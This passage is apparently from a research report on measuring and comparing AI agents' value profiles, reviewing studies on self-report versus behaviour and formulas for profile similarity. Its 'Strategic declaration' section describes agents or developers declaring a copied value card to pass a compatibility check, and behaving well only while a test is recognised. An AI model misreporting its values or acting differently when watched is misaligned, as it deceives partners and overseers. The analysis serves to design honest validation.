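Language models' self-ratings also seem to err in consistent directions. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities among Schwartz's ten values on a questionnaire with their priorities in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted the same way on a given value, and all ten did so on tradition and on benevolence. In the conflicts, the models gave more priority to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by, and less to more abstract concerns. A developer who relied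 on the questionnaire would therefore make similar mistakes about most models, and comparing two models' questionnaire results wouldn't reveal them.

Asking models for amounts of money instead of ratings would in principle produce a better scale. The difference between the amounts a model gives for two items should then equal the compensation it gives for swapping one for the other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' numerical judgements fit one stable utility in dollars, and concludes that they do not.

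In a forced ranking, the agent answers questions such as "Which is more important, privacy or speed?" for every pair of values, and its answers produce an order. In tests with several models as judges, *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that scores from rankings depended less on the choice of judge than scores from ratings alone. The order must still be converted into weights. Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys ways to construct plausible weights from such limited information. One simple rule gives five ranked values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides by 15. For A this yields 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, close to its real profile. But the agent with nearly flat weights has the same ranking and would get the same numbers, which are far from its own.

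### Inferring weights from choices

Developers can also work backwards from what an agent picks when values conflict. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each value *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and sets the probability that *i* wins against *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ)).

A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose an agent chooses privacy over speed in 80 percent of the cases when they conflict, and speed over cost in 60 percent. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives the model's prediction for privacy over cost, which is 6 to 1, or 86 percent, even if no test compared those two values directly. Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

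The strengths measure how reliably a value wins, which is not the same as how much it counts, so rescaling them to add up to 1 does not turn them into weights. For example, suppose an agent gives privacy a weight of 0.26 and speed 0.25, and never makes a mistake. If every test offers the full range of one against the full range of the other, the agent picks privacy every time. An error-free agent with weights of 0.50 on privacy and 0.01 on speed would produce the same record, and for both agents the gap between the fitted strengths would grow without limit.

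To separate these agents, a tester has to vary the amounts at stake. A price list does this by offering the same trade on gradually changing terms, and the point where the agent switches shows its rate of exchange. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses price lists among its fifteen kinds of choice task. It also models errors separately from preferences, by assuming that an agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option and that it occasionally picks at random.

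Another distortion occurs when preferences depend on context that the learner can't see. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the model then ranks options by their average probability of winning instead of their average worth. Suppose privacy is worth 1 point more than speed in six situations out of ten, and speed is worth 10 points more in the other four. Speed is ahead by 3.4 points on average, but the fitted model ranks privacy first because it wins more often.

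#### LitmusValues

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, apply this kind of inference to language models. Their method, LitmusValues, covers 16 values drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles. A Claude model wrote dilemmas with two possible actions each, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt promising trials for terminal patients. The Claude model also labelled the values behind each action. When the model under test picks an action, every value behind that action scores a win over the values behind the other. The researchers then rank the 16 values by Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses.

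Chiu and colleagues tested more than 20 models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The leading models from every developer ranked privacy first or second, but they disagreed on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values mattered more. The correlation between the ranking from these answers and the ranking from the model's choices, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy first in their choices but 14th when asked directly.

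The main weakness of LitmusValues for building a value profile is that it ignores the stakes. A win for protection counts the same whether it saved lives or prevented a minor inconvenience, so the result ranks the values but doesn't show how much of one an agent would give up for another. Each action also has several values behind it, so a value that usually appears on the same side as privacy gets credit for privacy's wins, whether or not it influenced the choice.

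#### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) infer how much models prefer certain outcomes without starting from a list of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and had 18 open and 5 proprietary models say which of two they would prefer. They typically asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. Some models always answer "A" when they are indifferent, and averaging over both orders turns those answers into an even split.

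They then fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the largest produced circular preferences in under 1 percent of the triples sampled. The pattern has held up since. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

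These utilities are assigned to outcomes, so a developer who wanted a weight for privacy would still have to score each outcome for privacy and measure how utility rises with that score. The closest thing to a weight in *Utility Engineering* is its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve U = *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* units of a good, then calculate how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of another. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But if *a* differs between goods, the rate depends on the quantities, so a single figure calls for the same caution as a weight without a range.

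Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models with each other using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the patterns of their utilities match, regardless of overall size. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, two agents built on strong models may look alike on general questions before their developers give them any instructions, and we can learn little about a particular pair from high similarity of this kind.

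#### Learning weights from behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer weights from sequences of actions. Their method first learns what each value means in a setting from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It then observes an agent and adjusts the weights until a simulated agent with those weights takes the same actions in the same situations about as often as the observed agent does. This second step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

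In tests on simulated agents with known weights, the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002 in a firefighting scenario with two values, professionalism and proximity (saving lives above all else). It was less accurate in the other scenario, which involved choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network. For an agent with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. An agent with the learned weights still chose the same routes, because faster roads also tend to use less fuel, so efficiency and sustainability rarely favor different routes. The learned weights also predicted 95 percent of the original agent's preferences between random pairs of routes.

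When values are correlated, two agents with different profiles may behave identically in every situation observed so far, and different observers may give the same agent different profiles. More data of the same kind won't help. An observer needs cases where the values conflict, such as a fast road that burns a lot of fuel. The experiments also favoured the method, since the simulated agents were designed to follow linear weights and the program had access to their full decision rules instead of a limited sample of trips.

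### Whether two agents' weights share a unit

Suppose a joint plan lowers A's utility by 0.30 on A's scale and raises B's by 0.40 on B's scale. These figures aren't enough to conclude that the plan does more good than harm. If a developer multiplied all of B's utilities by ten, B would make the same choices, so we can't tell from its choices which scale is right. Observing each agent separately fixes a unit for each one, but not a common unit.

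Scaling each agent's weights to add up to 1 makes them comparable only if moving all the listed values from worst to best matters equally to both agents. Suppose this total improvement is worth £100 to A's principal and £10,000 to B's. A's weight of 0.35 on reversibility then represents £35, while B's 0.15 represents £1,500, so B has far more to lose from an irreversible mistake despite its smaller weight. Converting the weights into money would give them a common unit, but £100 matters more to a poor principal than to a rich one.

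A developer can use profiles to compare two agents' trade-offs without a common unit. A trades speed against reversibility at 1 to 7 and B at 5 to 3, and these ratios are comparable if both developers used the same ranges and meant the same thing by "speed" and "reversibility". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume such shared meanings for all their agents, partly to make comparisons possible, but concede that this assumption may fail in a diverse society. Adding one agent's losses to another's gains requires a judgement about whose stakes are larger, which can't be made from the profiles.

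### How weights shift with context

A profile from one setting may be wrong in another. When Chiu and colleagues separated dilemmas by who was affected, the ten models they examined ranked privacy 5.9 places higher on average when humans were affected than when other AI systems were, and communication 6.3 places lower. A profile based on how an agent treats people could therefore be a poor guide to how it treats another AI agent.

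The evidence on other changes of context is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed stable when they placed their questions after long, unrelated software-engineering logs. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that preferences between countries shifted with the context in which a developer deploys a model. It also warns against standardising the results separately for each context, because this moves the baseline along with the preferences and confuses the two kinds of change. Rescaling each profile to add up to 1 carries a similar risk, because an agent that comes to care twice as much about everything in its medical work will keep the same weights.

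One response is to measure each context separately. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) takes everyday dilemmas from online communities and calculates how often a model prefers one value to another when both are present, first over all the dilemmas and then for each community. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave context-dependent weights to future work, giving the example of a driver who normally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

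An agent's weights can shift without a change in what it values. An agent that gives privacy more weight with medical records than with delivery addresses may be trading privacy against other values at the same rate but over a wider range, because a leak of medical records does more harm. If its developer states the ranges, a partner can work out the new weights without another test. By contrast, the payments agent's trade-off between speed and a log changes depending on whether the payment is final, so its partner needs to know which set of weights applies.

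## Whether measured values predict what an agent does

A developer can list an agent's values carefully and weight them over stated ranges, but the resulting profile may still predict little about how the agent behaves. C's profile gives reversibility a weight of 0.25 and speed 0.15. Those weights are useful to a partner only if C archives the old customer files when the two values conflict.

Psychologists face the same problem with traits such as conscientiousness, which nobody can observe directly. To establish construct validity, they look for several kinds of evidence. The items in a test should cover the trait, and repeated measurements should agree with each other and with measurements made by other methods. The result should also predict something outside the test. A compatibility score, for instance, should predict how agents' joint work turns out. Good evidence of one kind doesn't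 make up for a lack of another. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives perfectly repeatable readings, but they don't track the temperature.

### Coverage

A short list of values may not stand in for the ones left out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested a version of this in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They had five language models answer a standard survey as if from 65 different countries, which gave each country a score on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and long-term orientation. They then grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, and again using every smaller selection. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, and the same was true of survey answers from real people.

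This evidence is indirect, because the models were acting as countries rather than stating their own priorities. But it doesn't support the idea that two agents that agree on privacy and cost will probably agree on reversibility too.

Even a complete list of values covers only part of compatibility. Two agents with the same priorities can still fail at a joint task because one misreads the other's messages or lacks permission to do its share. A score based on values can't predict such failures.

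### Agreement between repeated measurements

Models answer the same question very consistently. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire of 300 items, 30 times each, with every item in a fresh conversation. The items described habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers to the directly worded items fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The correlation between runs was at least 0.965 for every trait. (A correlation of 0 would mean that neither measure helps to predict the other.)

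A harder test is to ask the same question in a slightly different format. Khan and colleagues asked their five models 180 opinion questions, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. In a second experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Some preferences, such as the one about hierarchy, moved little, but others shifted considerably when the model had to give reasons before its rating or when the prompt called it a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

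Khan and colleagues also re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. GPT-4o again showed unequal preferences when it had to favour one country, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when the scale included that option. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask the question. The model may instead be giving the most acceptable answer available, with a forced choice showing how it would break a tie. An agent with one delivery slot left and two customers waiting can't answer "no preference", so a partner may learn more from the forced choice. In either case, a profile should state which format produced it.

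A model's values may still be measurable. Khan and colleagues warn against concluding otherwise from these results and accept that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances. In practice, a developer should vary the wording, the order of the options and the response scale, and publish the spread of results along with the average. If A's weight on privacy runs from 0.15 to 0.35 across formats, the published figure of 0.25 can't support a comparison with an agent at 0.20.

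### Agreement between methods

Some of Contreras's items were direct statements about a tendency, and others described a situation and offered four responses. The two kinds were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067. If one developer used direct statements and another used scenarios, their profiles might therefore not be comparable, even though each method gives steady results on its own.

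The difference may be larger between answering questions and doing a job. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the values of agents that take actions. It has 394 simulated work environments in 16 domains, each with data and tools that an agent can use, and 4,335 tasks that set two values against each other. The values come from 28 psychological inventories with 332 values in total. The instructions don't mention the conflict, so the agent reveals its priorities only through what it does. Each task has two reference solutions, one favouring each value, and a list of observable actions that distinguish them. Psychologists reviewed every task. A language model reads the agent's full sequence of actions and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each item on the list. An agent's adherence to a value is its weighted share of the available points, on a scale that appears to run from 0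 to 10.

Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and found that the same model could have quite different priorities in the two formats. Their "Agent–LLM Value Non-Identity" theorem proves less than its name suggests. It establishes that the two profiles are always equal only if the model and the agent respond identically to every input, and the experiment is needed to determine whether they do.

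An agent's adherence scores can also depend on the software around the model. A harness is the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, passing it results and deciding when it acts again. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses. In 74 percent of 93 cases, the adherence score varied by more than 1 point between harnesses, and in 26 percent it varied by more than 2. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity was 4.08 in a basic harness and 8.48 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

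Dong and colleagues compare these shifts with the differences between models, whose average adherence varied by only 0.33 to 1.25 points on four inventories. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, because an average over many values varies less than a single value does. Models also differ widely on single values. On respect for authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09. But the harness clearly has a large effect, and a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, because Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. A value profile therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a partner needs a card that names both.

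Two methods of measuring values gave very different rankings for privacy. In the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues, the leading models all ranked privacy first or second of 16 values. On an inventory of 14 everyday values, all 14 models that Dong and colleagues tested placed it among the bottom three. The two studies tested different models, and "privacy" may also have had different meanings, since in an inventory made for people it can mean time alone as well as control over data. Comparing a privacy weight from one study with a weight from the other would therefore tell a developer very little.

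### From stated values to conduct

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured how closely models' choices match the values they state. They tested seven models on 56 of Schwartz's values in 132 settings, each a combination of a country and a topic, such as work in India. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one going against it, for a total of 14,784. Each tested model first stated how much it agreed with the value, then chose between the two actions in a separate task. The researchers used eight wordings of each task and averaged the answers.

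They define the distance between statement and action for value *k* in setting *i* as

*D*ᵢₖ = |*v*ᵢₖ − *a*ᵢₖ|,

where *v* is the stated support for the value and *a* is the support shown by the chosen actions, both on the same normalised scale. If a model's stated support for independence is 0.9 and its choices show 0.4, the distance is 0.5. Averaging the distances over all the settings for one country or topic shows where a model's statements are least reliable. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, had a large gap on "choosing own goals" in the Philippines and a small one in the United States. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. But it also discards the direction, so an agent that protects privacy more than it claims gets the same distance as one that protects it less.

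Statements and actions conflicted in 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting, depending on the model. But the models supported most values most of the time, so always guessing "supports the value" would be wrong in only about 20 to 30 percent of cases. Shen and colleagues therefore stress the F1 score, a stricter measure that here rewards correct predictions of the rarer answer, "disagree". A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets about 0.3. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.179.

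Some of the gap may come from the test materials. Annotators judged 88 percent of a sample of 90 action descriptions to be correct, so some apparent mismatches could come from faulty descriptions. The models also chose from sentences describing actions, and their choices had no consequences.

Contreras avoided this last weakness by collecting 2,500 free responses to ordinary requests and having 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated their responses was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, so the models clearly differed in how cautious they were, but the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity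 had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero. Twenty-five models are too few to estimate any one correlation precisely, but a strong average correlation is very unlikely. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-ratings were inconsistently related to responses to described situations, and for several traits higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour.

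Training models to follow the same written standard doesn't guarantee that they'll act alike either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They scored twelve models' responses from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 cases. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains them to follow one published specification, so cards filled in from that specification would have been identical for all five. Yet these five models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, even after near-duplicates were removed.

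One reason is that the specification doesn't resolve every conflict. All of OpenAI's models failed to comply with it in 9.7 percent of the high-disagreement cases and 0.7 percent of the low-disagreement ones. In some of these cases, two of its principles required opposite responses. A short alignment card leaves many more conflicts unresolved.

Judgments of an agent's conduct can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether responses complied with the specification, and the models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Judges can also share a bias, which comparing them with each other would not reveal. In the study by Contreras, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used a language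 model to check agents' cards could conclude that the cards were fairly accurate when people who read the same responses would disagree.

### The case for stable values

The best evidence that self-descriptions can predict conduct comes from more specific questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that earlier tests relied too much on broad personality traits, which predict particular acts poorly even in people. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a game of risk, and then gave them that task in the same conversation. Across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people, and for honesty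 alone it was 0.67. For the best broad traits, it was only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

However, a partner needs the prediction to hold in a later conversation, and there the results were mixed. The link between what models stated and what they did persisted for honesty and implicit bias, but broke down for sycophancy, where behaviour depended heavily on the immediate prompt. For implicit bias, the link was negative. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes later produced more stereotyped answers, so a partner who believed the statement would do worse than one who ignored it.

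Kocielnik and colleagues obtained these correlations by varying the settings and prompts of one model at a time and checking whether its statements and behaviour changed together. Contreras compared models with each other, which is closer to what a compatibility score does. A model's statements could follow changes in its own behaviour quite well and still be useless for telling which of two models is more cautious.

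Values inferred from choices look more stable than declared ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same developer often share priorities. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence from Chiu and colleagues that the preferences a model shows in dilemmas can predict risky behaviour. A valid measure needs to predict behaviour outside the test in this way. The 14 models in Agent-ValueBench shared many priorities, and several deviations from the shared pattern appeared both in how closely a model adhered to a value and in which value it put first.

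Some values also seem harder to change than others. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* invited ten models to criticise each of Schwartz's ten values. On average, all ten models opposed stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition, but none opposed self-direction or universalism. When asked for an immediate choice with high stakes, all ten gave security higher priority. A developer could at least predict a shift that occurs in every model and allow for it.

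On balance, a developer can measure regularities in how agents behave if the measurement is based on the agents' choices, covers the kind of task at hand, and runs in the harness the agent will use. The evidence that the words on a card predict behavior is much weaker.

### Strategic declaration

Unlike the models in the studies above, an agent that must pass a check before it can start work has something to gain from its answers. If its objective is to complete a purchase, and a partner's software requires a matching profile first, declaring one is a useful step towards the purchase. The agent can have this incentive without wishing to harm anyone, and its developer shares it, because customers notice when other agents turn theirs away.

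In the worked example, B's developer can make B's card identical to A's by moving 0.20 from speed to reversibility. Any formula that compares the cards will then give a perfect score, but B will still delete the old customer files in the joint task.

False declarations make the score less informative even for honest agents. Suppose 60 of 100 possible partners are compatible with A, and honest cards would always show which ones. If all the cards are honest, 60 partners pass and all of them are compatible. If 20 of the 40 incompatible partners copy a card that passes, 80 pass and 75 percent of them are compatible. If all 40 copy it, everyone passes and 60 percent are compatible, the same rate A's developer could expect from picking partners at random.

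The values a model expresses are easy to change. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* told two models to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, using each of the ten values in turn. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 cases, including those for power, which one model had otherwise ranked ninth and the other tenth.

An operator can also steer what an agent does. Dong and colleagues gave three agents a target order of five moral values, chosen to be very different from their usual one. When the order was in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in exactly the intended place. When it was in a skill, a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7 with the best harness for each agent, and GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole order. Developers can therefore put a declared profile into practice, though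 a dishonest one could load the skill for a test and remove it afterwards.

A partner can make copying harder by choosing test cases itself and keeping them secret. The useful cases are those where the declared and suspected profiles lead to different choices. A case that sets cost against privacy would not expose B, because A and B weight those two values identically. The old customer files would expose B, because the copied card implies that B should archive them. If B deletes them instead, the card is wrong or B has made a mistake, and a few similar cases would show which. An agent that recognises the test can still behave well until it ends. A developer could therefore add later consequences, such as a deposit that the other principal loses if the logs of the real task contradict the card. Honest agents would seldom lose the deposit, so the requirement would cost them less than it would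 cost dishonest ones.

### How to validate a compatibility score

To validate a compatibility score, researchers would have to score many pairs of agents, let each pair work together, and check whether the low-scoring pairs had more conflict. A search found no such study for AAP's coherence score or any other value compatibility score. The closest materials are in Agent-ValueBench, which has working environments and tasks built around value conflicts but tests one agent at a time.

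To test the score, researchers would fix the formula, score every pair, and publish the scores before any joint work begins, so that nobody can adjust the formula to fit the results. They would then run pairs from the whole range of scores, because a study of only high-scoring pairs couldn't show whether the rejected pairs would have done just as well. The runs should take place in a sandbox, where a failure harms nobody, and with the same harnesses that the agents use in practice.

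The researchers also need a definition of conflict that doesn't depend on the profiles. If they calculated the damage from the same weights as the score, the score would predict the damage partly because the two shared inputs. It would be better for each principal to write down in advance which outcomes would be unacceptable. Human reviewers who don't know the scores would then read the logs and record whether either agent caused such an outcome for the other's principal. They could also count abandoned tasks and actions by one agent that the other undid. Some failures will have nothing to do with values, so each agent should also work with a copy of itself. If two copies of B fail as often as A and B do together, different values are probably not the cause.

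Suppose that 200 pairs complete the study and 40 of them have a conflict. The score flagged 50 pairs as incompatible, with these results:

| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as incompatible | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 135 | 150 |

The score classified 160 pairs correctly (25 + 135), or 80 percent. Predicting "no conflict" for every pair would have been just as accurate, but the score still helps identify conflicts in a way that accuracy alone doesn't show. Half of the flagged pairs had a conflict, compared with only a tenth of the others.

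The researchers should next compare the score with simple rules that don't use values. One rule would flag every task that includes an irreversible step, another any agent that often had conflicts with earlier partners, and a third any pair built on different models. If the rule about irreversible steps also flags 50 pairs and catches 24 of the 40 conflicts, the score has caught only one more, which hardly justifies collecting profiles. The score could still be useful if it caught different conflicts, so the researchers should test whether adding it to the simple rules improves the prediction. They should also replace the measured weights with equal ones to see whether the weights contribute anything beyond the list.

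The number of pairs can make such a study look larger than it is. In a group of 100 agents, each one appears in 99 pairs, so one quarrelsome agent can produce dozens of conflicts with the same cause. The researchers should therefore set aside whole agents for testing. They could develop the formula on the 2,415 pairs among 70 agents and test it on the 435 pairs among the other 30.

A last round would repeat the study after telling developers how the score works and giving access only to agents that pass. If the score predicts conflict well in the first round but poorly in this one, it is informative when profiles are honest, but developers can't rely on it to screen unfamiliar agents. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of task, models and harnesses in the study. A developer who changes the harness would need to retest at least a sample of the pairs, since the same change can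 move two agents' values in opposite directions.

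## Formulas for comparing two value profiles

Even if the developers of A, B and C have agreed on a list of values, set their weights over the same ranges and checked the profiles against the agents' conduct, they still need a formula that turns two rows of five weights into one number. Dozens exist, and four common ones give very different scores for the same pair of agents.

### Four measures on the example profiles

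The Jaccard index compares only the names on the two lists. It divides the number of values that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. A, B and C list the same five values, so every pair scores 5/5 = 1.00. If A's developer added a sixth value, such as fairness, A's score with either partner would fall to 5/6 = 0.83, because the index counts a value missing from one list as a disagreement. Because it ignores weights, it is the only one of the four formulas that works on cards like Mnemom's, which have none.

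Cosine similarity treats each profile as an arrow in a space with one dimension per value, and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way. It multiplies the two agents' weights on each value, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²).

For A and B, the products are 0.0125 for speed, 0.0225 for cost, 0.0625 for privacy, 0.0525 for reversibility and 0.0400 for transparency, which add up to 0.19. The lengths are √0.25 = 0.500 for A and √0.21 = 0.458 for B, so the similarity is 0.19 / (0.500 × 0.458) = 0.83. For A and C, the products add up to 0.21. C's length is also 0.458, so the similarity is 0.21 / (0.500 × 0.458) = 0.92.

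Large weights dominate the cosine because they produce the largest products. The overall size of a profile's weights doesn't affect it, so one developer can use weights that add up to 1 while the other uses points out of 200. But since weights are never negative, the cosine can't fall below 0, and it rarely gets close. An agent that weights all five values equally, and so has no priorities, scores 0.89 with A, which is higher than B's score.

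The overlap score adds up the absolute differences between the weights, halves the total and subtracts it from 1:

overlap(*a*, *b*) = 1 − ½ Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

The formula halves the total because any extra weight an agent places on one value must come from the others, so the sum counts every disagreement twice. A and B differ by 0.20 on speed and 0.20 on reversibility, which gives 1 − 0.40/2 = 0.80. A and C differ by 0.10 on each of four values, which also adds up to 0.40 and gives the same score. Adding up the smaller of the two weights on each value produces the same result, so a score of 0.80 means that the agents place 80 percent of their weight identically. The score doesn't show which values differ, or whether the disagreement is concentrated on two values or spread over four.

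Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order of the weights. It classifies every pair of values as concordant if both agents rank the same value higher, discordant if they rank different values higher, and neither if either agent ties the two.

| Pair of values | A puts first | B puts first | C puts first | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, cost | Cost | Speed | Cost | Discordant | Concordant |
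| Speed, privacy | Privacy | Tie | Tie | Neither | Neither |
| Speed, reversibility | Reversibility | Speed | Reversibility | Discordant | Concordant |
| Speed, transparency | Transparency | Speed | Transparency | Discordant | Concordant |
| Cost, privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Cost | Concordant | Discordant |
| Cost, reversibility | Reversibility | Tie | Tie | Neither | Neither |
| Cost, transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Cost | Concordant | Discordant |
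| Privacy, reversibility | Reversibility | Privacy | Reversibility | Discordant | Concordant |
| Privacy, transparency | Privacy | Privacy | Transparency | Concordant | Discordant |
| Reversibility, transparency | Reversibility | Transparency | Reversibility | Discordant | Concordant |

Of the ten pairs, A and B have three concordant and five discordant, so their correlation is (3 − 5)/10 = −0.20. A and C have five concordant and three discordant, so their correlation is (5 − 3)/10 = +0.20.

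Kendall's measure suits ordinal ratings because it needs only an order, but it ignores the size of every gap. It can also change sharply when the weights change slightly. Suppose B's developer shifts 0.01 from speed to privacy and 0.01 from cost to reversibility. Both pairs of values that were tied in B's profile are now in the same order as in A's, so the correlation rises from −0.20 to 0, while the overlap score stays at 0.80. Few measurements of an agent's values are precise enough for a shift of 0.01 to be meaningful.

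The results for all three pairs are:

| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Overlap score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |

A and B are identical by the first measure and mildly opposed by the last. B and C have a cosine of 0.90 but the most negative rank correlation in the table. All of these figures are arithmetically correct, and each is based on a reasonable definition of "similar".

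### Level, spread and shape

Psychologists have argued since the middle of the last century about formulas for comparing profiles, such as the personalities of two spouses or the values of an employee and an employer. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's *Assessing the Similarity between Profiles* (1953) distinguished three ways two profiles can be alike. Elevation is a profile's average score, and scatter is how widely the scores spread around that average. Shape is the pattern of highs and lows that remains once both profiles have the same elevation and scatter.

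In the worked example, the profiles can't differ in elevation because each one's five weights were rescaled to add up to 1, so they always average 0.20. The profiles do differ in scatter, which *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, defines as the square root of the summed squared deviations from the average. Scatter is 0.22 for A, which has strong priorities, and 0.10 for both B and C, which have mild ones.

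The Pearson correlation between the weights measures only shape. It is −0.45 for A and B, +0.45 for A and C, and −1.00 for B and C. B and C have exactly opposite shapes, with C 0.05 below the average wherever B is 0.05 above it. Their cosine is still 0.90, mainly because both are close to equal weights.

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two profiles, combines scatter and shape. If *S* is an agent's scatter and *r* the correlation, its square is

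*D*² = (*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ)² + 2*S*ₐ*S*ᵦ(1 − *r*).

For A and B this is 0.015 + 0.065 = 0.08, and for A and C it is 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.04. The scatter terms are equal, so C is closer to A only because its shape is more like A's. The overlap score is the same for both pairs because it doesn't square the differences. Squaring makes two gaps of 0.20 count twice as much as four gaps of 0.10.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Euclidean distance to compare AI agents in *Beyond Alignment*. They assigned the agents different national cultures, had them answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey, and calculated the distance between each pair's answers as a share of the largest possible distance. When all five agents used the same language model, the average distance was at most 36.12 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 44.07 for the corresponding human populations. Random variation in the models'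 answers alone produced distances of 6.98 to 15.21. Because the distance includes this noise as well as any disagreement, a developer should first measure the distance between two runs of the same agent.

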